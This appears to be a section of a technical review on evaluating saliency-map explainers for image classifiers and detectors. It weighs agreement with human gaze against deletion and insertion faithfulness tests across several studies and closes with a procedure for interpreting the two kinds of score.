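In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four explainers and an edge detector on a small network that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. They removed up to 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels, once starting with the most important pixels and once starting with the least important. If a map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

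The two tests produced opposite rankings. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel by the sensitivity of the score to it, was among the best when the most important pixels were replaced first and the worst when the least important were replaced first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test, although its maps contain no information about the network. Edge maps give low importance to flat areas of colour, and replacing a few pixels there with an average colour removes little information that a network uses.

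This is also relevant to insertion because, as *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, notes, deleting the least important parts first produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order, if both use the same fill. Tomsett and colleagues therefore in effect tested roughly the last tenth of an insertion curve.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether the explainers ranked in the same order from picture to picture, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. An average over thousands of pictures can still be precise, but it is little help in deciding which explainer to trust on the next picture. They caution that they tested only one network and that others may behave differently.

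Smoothness also affects the results. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) found that blurring its explanation maps improved their insertion scores and worsened their deletion scores. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which concerns models that label every pixel, found that broad maps tended to score better on insertion, and advises against ranking explainers by insertion alone. Gaze density maps are smooth and often broad, so if an explainer scores well on both gaze agreement and insertion, the smoothness of its maps may account for part of both scores.

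A deletion score might change if the deleted pixels were filled differently, so when it conflicts with a gaze score, the gaze score is not necessarily the one that is wrong about the model.

### An explainer trained to match gaze

Liu and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same maps, then trained an explainer to match human gaze and measured both again. They tested two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, on 144 ImageNet pictures from 18 categories, using the naming gaze and explanation gaze that Qi and colleagues had recorded for these pictures. They also tested two object detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on two sets of 160 driving scenes, using the gaze of people searching for vehicles (49 people for one set and 27 for the other).

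They measured plausibility by CC and the root mean square error between the two maps, and did not use SIM. They measured faithfulness by deletion with randomly coloured fill and insertion onto a black image, in 100 steps. For the detectors, they stopped once the changed area equalled the combined area of the detected boxes. They scored deletion by how far the model's output dropped, so a higher deletion score is better, the reverse of the usual convention.

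Their explainer, HAG-XAI, starts from the same ingredients as Grad-CAM: the grids $A^k$ in a late layer, and the gradients of an object's score $y^m$ with respect to them. Grad-CAM averages each grid's gradients into one weight. HAG-XAI keeps them separate, so that a gradient can count in one place and not in another:

$$S = G_2 * \sum_m N\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_1 * \varphi_1\big(\tfrac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\big)\big)\odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big)\Big)$$

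The functions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ multiply positive and negative values by separate factors. $G_1$ and $G_2$ are Gaussian blurs with adjustable width and strength, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and $N$ scales each object's map to sum to 1 so that large vehicles don't dominate. For a classifier, there is only one score and no $N$. Training adjusted eight numbers, two for each $\varphi$ and two for each $G$, to raise CC with gaze and lower the squared error, and left the model unchanged.

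#### Classifiers

Before any training, Liu and colleagues scored the human gaze maps as if they were explanations. The gaze maps were less faithful to the classifiers than Grad-CAM's maps, though explanation gaze was more faithful than naming gaze. After training, HAG-XAI's CC with explanation gaze rose above 0.7 on held-out pictures, but its faithfulness was "slightly" lower than that of the existing explainers in every comparison except insertion on Xception. Liu and colleagues chart these faithfulness results without printing the values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

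They attribute this to people and classifiers using partly different features. Grad-CAM already highlighted the classifier's features fairly well, and adjusting its maps towards human gaze moved them away from those features.

#### Detectors

For the detectors, the human maps were mostly more faithful than the gradient-based maps, and training on gaze improved most scores. The table shows results on the first set of scenes. FullGrad-CAM++ is an untrained version of the formula above, without the blurs or the scaling by object.

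| Detector and explainer | CC with gaze | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5s, FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.36 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| YOLO-v5s, trained blur only | 0.67 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| YOLO-v5s, full HAG-XAI | 0.69 | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN, FullGrad-CAM++ | 0.54 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained blur only | 0.64 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Faster R-CNN, full HAG-XAI | 0.72 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

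Three of the four faithfulness scores rose. The fourth, deletion on Faster R-CNN, fell, but Liu and colleagues discount this drop because the untrained maps for that detector are fragmented into a grid. Deleting many scattered pieces can severely damage an image even if none of them is important.

They suggest that people and detectors use similar features, but that existing explainers combine gradients and grids badly. Gaze helps to find a better combination. HAG-XAI also worked without new gaze data. Using the settings learned on driving scenes, with a detector trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it scored 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion over 5,000 pictures, compared with 0.741 and 0.109 for Grad-CAM.

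However, most of the improvement on the driving scenes came from blur. On YOLO-v5s, blur alone produced about 95% of the gain on both faithfulness tests. Blurring tends to raise insertion scores anyway, so the insertion results are weaker evidence than they look. The deletion gain on YOLO-v5s is more convincing, because blurring made deletion worse in the 2019 study. Perhaps YOLO's raw maps mark only small specks on each vehicle, and blur spreads them over the parts that detection depends on. If so, gaze was useful mainly for choosing the width of the blur, and one could have chosen it by maximizing the deletion score on a separate set of scenes.

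#### Can a human map be faithful to a detector?

The task makes it less surprising that a record of where people looked could explain a detector better than a method with access to the detector's internals. People searching for vehicles have to look at vehicles, and a detector trained to draw boxes around vehicles depends heavily on the pixels inside those boxes. A classifier only has to label the image, so it can use anything that correlates with the label, including the background.

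The result has limits even for detectors. In the conference version of the work, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an untrained gradient-based explainer beat the human map on YOLO-v5s when only a small share of the pixels had been deleted, but the human map did better after more were deleted. The human map seems to have covered the useful area well without picking out the pixels that mattered most.

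The same human map is also used for both detectors, and it would stay the same if someone retrained either of them to rely on the road surface. A good deletion score shows that the marked places matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the map would change if the model did, as an explainer's map needs to. Liu and colleagues conclude that their finding justifies using gaze as a benchmark for explainers. That is reasonable for similar detectors and scenes, but their own classifier results count against extending it further.

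The results also don't show that a more human-looking map is more faithful on a given picture. For the untrained full-gradient explainers, CC with gaze had a correlation with insertion across pictures of 0.18 on YOLO-v5s and 0.09 on Faster R-CNN. Its correlations with deletion were -0.03 and -0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. Even the largest correlation, 0.18, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in faithfulness.

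### Training the model on gaze

HAG-XAI changes the explainer but not the model's predictions, so if its maps match human gaze more closely, only the way they present the model's computation has changed. Training the model on gaze can change the computation, although the maps may change more than the model does, as happened in one experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* describes training a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on SALICON's mouse-based attention maps. The author used 10,000 pictures for training and 5,000 others for testing, and changed only the self-attention weights, about a third of the network. Training gave equal weight to two aims. The first was to bring the network's attention map, computed by Attention Rollout, closer to the human map. The second was to keep the final summary vector, from which the network computes its answer, close to that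 of the original network.

CC, SIM, NSS, AUC and Kullback-Leibler divergence all improved over both the original network and a control trained on human maps from the wrong pictures. CC rose on every test picture. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and ObjectNet, a set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, and Bayes factors between 89 and 243 favoured no difference. The same approach failed on a ResNet-50, whose CC with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11, SIM from 0.59 to 0.45 and accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

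The study has no deletion, insertion or other faithfulness test. This omission is serious because the second training aim rewarded the transformer for keeping its final summary the same while its attention map changed, so stable accuracy is partly what the training was designed to produce. The transformer might reach the same summary from more human-like evidence, or from the old evidence with a different-looking attention map. Deleting the top-ranked pixels before and after training would help distinguish these cases, as would the noise test from *Saliency-R1*, which needs no explanation map.

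The author argues that the network did not merely learn to copy human maps, citing the sizes of the objects it attends to. The original network slightly favoured large objects (a difference in attention of -0.007), while people favoured small ones (+0.030), as did the trained network (+0.009). Nobody trained it on object size directly, but the human maps it learned from contain the preference for small objects, so a network that copied them would pick it up as well.

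Matching gaze can also lower accuracy. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. They used the recordings to train a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning and gives a picture location for each step. They measured alignment as how much better than chance the model's locations predict human fixations, on average, in bits per fixation. By this measure, one half of the human data predicted the other half at 1.97 bits.

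| First-stage training | Alignment | Accuracy | Alignment after second stage | Accuracy after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 0.71 | 64.2% | 0.99 | 68.8% |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 1.04 | 55.9% | 1.03 | 65.3% |
| Gaze as a flexible guide | 0.84 | 65.3% | 1.15 | 68.8% |

Following every fixation gave the closest match to people after the first stage, but accuracy was 8 points lower than without gaze and no better than with fixations from the wrong pictures (55.8%). Sarch and colleagues point out that people look back at things for reasons that don't apply to the model, such as limited memory. Their measure covers the locations the model writes down, not its internal attention, so it doesn't test faithfulness either.

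### After gaze becomes a target

Once training has rewarded maps for matching human gaze, we should expect them to get high gaze scores whether or not they are faithful. Suppose faithful and unfaithful maps both score high 95% of the time. Someone who thought a map was equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful should still think so after seeing a high score. Testing on new pictures doesn't solve this, because a high score there only shows that the maps also imitate gaze on pictures outside the training set.

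*Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained a model for first-person video with a penalty for attending to places people didn't look at. The share of its ten most attended patches that fell within human gaze rose from 42% to 68%. A similar penalty in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) raised the share of gaze inside a robot model's top ten patches from 19% to 51%. These increases show that the training worked. *Gaze-VLM* also calls the alignment a key factor in the model's better performance, but the training may have improved both without one causing the other.

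In the experiment by Sarch and colleagues, the gaze score remained independent for one model, which was never given gaze data. The second training stage rewarded correct answers and the right format. As this model's accuracy rose during that stage, it moved closer to human fixations, from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. This is some evidence that solving these tasks well involves pointing to places people look at.

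Faithfulness scores also stop being independent evidence when an explainer is optimized for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an explainer that optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. It checks the result with two ways of altering the image, because the scores depend on how the image is altered. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion curve and then examines the computation inside the network. It notes that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to recover the network's output along that particular sequence of altered images. An explainer optimized for such scores needs at least one test that it wasn't optimized for.

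### Can stability replace gaze?

The stability measure that Zhukov and colleagues proposed as a substitute for gaze data is the Lipschitz constant

$$L_x = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

where $e_x$ is the explanation map of picture $x$, and $x'$ runs over distorted versions of the picture. From their 50 pictures they made 2,000 distorted ones for each of four kinds of distortion, and they computed maps for a ResNet-50 with FEM, MLFEM and Grad-CAM. The table gives the correlation between $L$ and CC with human attention.

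| Distortion | FEM, still correct | MLFEM, still correct | Grad-CAM, still correct | FEM, now wrong | MLFEM, now wrong | Grad-CAM, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Brightness | 0.20 | 0.20 | -0.01 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

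Zhukov and colleagues conclude that $L$ can replace gaze data except when brightness changes. The sign is a problem, as it was for SIM. A higher $L$ means less stable maps, but they describe higher values as better when they introduce the measure. The highest correlation, 0.83, comes from pictures the network got wrong, where, by their own argument, there is least reason to expect a match with gaze.

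Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because $L$ divides the distance between the maps by the distance between the pictures, which grows with distortion. Suppose that stronger distortion increases the distance between the pictures from 10 to 20 to 40, while the distance between the maps grows only from 5 to 6 to 7. $L$ then falls from 0.50 to 0.30 to 0.18. If CC with gaze also falls from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.35 because the maps get worse, $L$ and CC correlate at 0.95 simply because both fall as distortion increases. Zhukov and colleagues report that CC changed fairly little with the noise level, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

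A correlation within one explainer also can't show that choosing an explainer by $L$ would give the right one. Testing that would require ranking many explainers by $L$ and by agreement with gaze, then comparing the rankings. Three explainers are too few, because two unrelated rankings of three agree completely one time in six. An explainer that draws the same central blob on every picture doesn't use the model at all, yet its $L$ is 0, the most stable result possible.

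Even a strong correlation with gaze would not make stability a measure of faithfulness. If $L$ correlates with CC at 0.83, and CC correlates with faithfulness at an assumed 0.50, then the correlation between $L$ and faithfulness can lie anywhere in

$$0.83 \times 0.50 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.83^2)(1-0.50^2)} = 0.415 \pm 0.483$$

or from about -0.07 to 0.90. The table supports at most a narrower use. $L$ might help predict which pictures a given explainer will match to gaze, if someone first confirms the relation on new pictures with the distortion level held fixed.

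### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using tests whose right answer is known in advance. In the simplest, they compute a map, replace the network's weights with random numbers, either layer by layer or all at once, to destroy what it has learned, and compute the map again. CC between the two maps measures how much the map changed. If it hardly changed, it can't be showing what the network learned. A related check keeps the weights and computes the map for a different category. *READ* uses a central map and a random map as controls for both checks. Neither changes, because neither depends on the weights or the category. A human gaze map would also fail the weight check, however well it did on deletion.

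Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, a point *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) makes about sanity checks in general. A map could change completely when the model's weights change and still mark the wrong places both before and after.

A planted shortcut gives a more specific answer. The coloured squares of Dembinsky and colleagues are an example, and the procedure goes like this:

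1. Add a small mark to the training pictures that indicates the category, in a place people have no reason to look at, and train a network on them.
2. Show the network the mark without the object, and the object without the mark. If it succeeds only with the mark, the mark is what it uses.
3. Compute explanation maps and measure how much of their importance falls on the mark.
4. Repeat with a network trained on the same pictures with the mark placed at random, which should ignore it.

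The second step is essential because a network may ignore the mark or use both the mark and the object, and then the right map is unknown. A method that finds a bright square in a corner may still miss subtler evidence. Early in their work, Tomsett and colleagues tried artificial pictures with known answers and found that the results did not carry over to more complex networks and pictures.

Fresz and colleagues use ordinary photographs instead. They arrange four in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the target category and two from other categories, and measure what share of the positive importance falls on the target pictures. A flat map scores 50%, and an explainer that outlines every object also scores 50% on average. The test assumes that evidence for a category appears only in that category's pictures, which may be false if, say, a cat photograph contains something the network associates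 with sports cars. Fresz and colleagues also describe a stricter version by Rao and colleagues, in which each output of the network receives only one part of the mosaic, so any importance elsewhere must be wrong. Mosaics can't show whether an explainer marks the right place within a photograph.

### Deciding what to do with the scores

Researchers who have both kinds of score can work through them in this order:

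1. Randomize the weights and change the category. If the maps hardly change, reject the explainer for this network, whatever its gaze score.
2. Run deletion and insertion with at least two fills. Count faithfulness as high only if the explainer clearly beats a random order, a central blob and a blurred edge map under both fills. If the fills disagree, treat faithfulness as undecided and try a planted shortcut or mosaics.
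3. Compute CC and SIM. Count plausibility as high if both clearly exceed the central blob's scores, and report the human ceiling beside them.
4. Look up the combination below.

| Plausibility | Faithfulness | Most likely situation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network relies on places people also look at, and the maps show them | Use the maps. If gaze was a training target, rely on the faithfulness tests alone |
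| Low | High | The network uses something people don't look at | Keep the explainer and investigate the network |
| High | Low | The maps show what people expect and not what the network used | Don't present them as explanations, and draw no conclusion about the network |
| Low | Low | The explainer doesn't suit the network, or there is a mistake in the code | Check that maps and pictures line up, then try another explainer |

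The procedure is better suited to grading an explainer over a set of pictures than to approving or rejecting a single map, because the rankings Tomsett and colleagues found varied so much from picture to picture.

When a map has low plausibility but high faithfulness, the next step is to look for the highlighted feature in other images. If it is a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the training data need fixing. If it is a real sign of disease that radiologists seldom look at directly, the network may be right, and its users need to know what the maps highlight. Retuning the explainer until its maps look more human would hide either finding, and with Liu and colleagues' classifiers it usually also made the maps less faithful.
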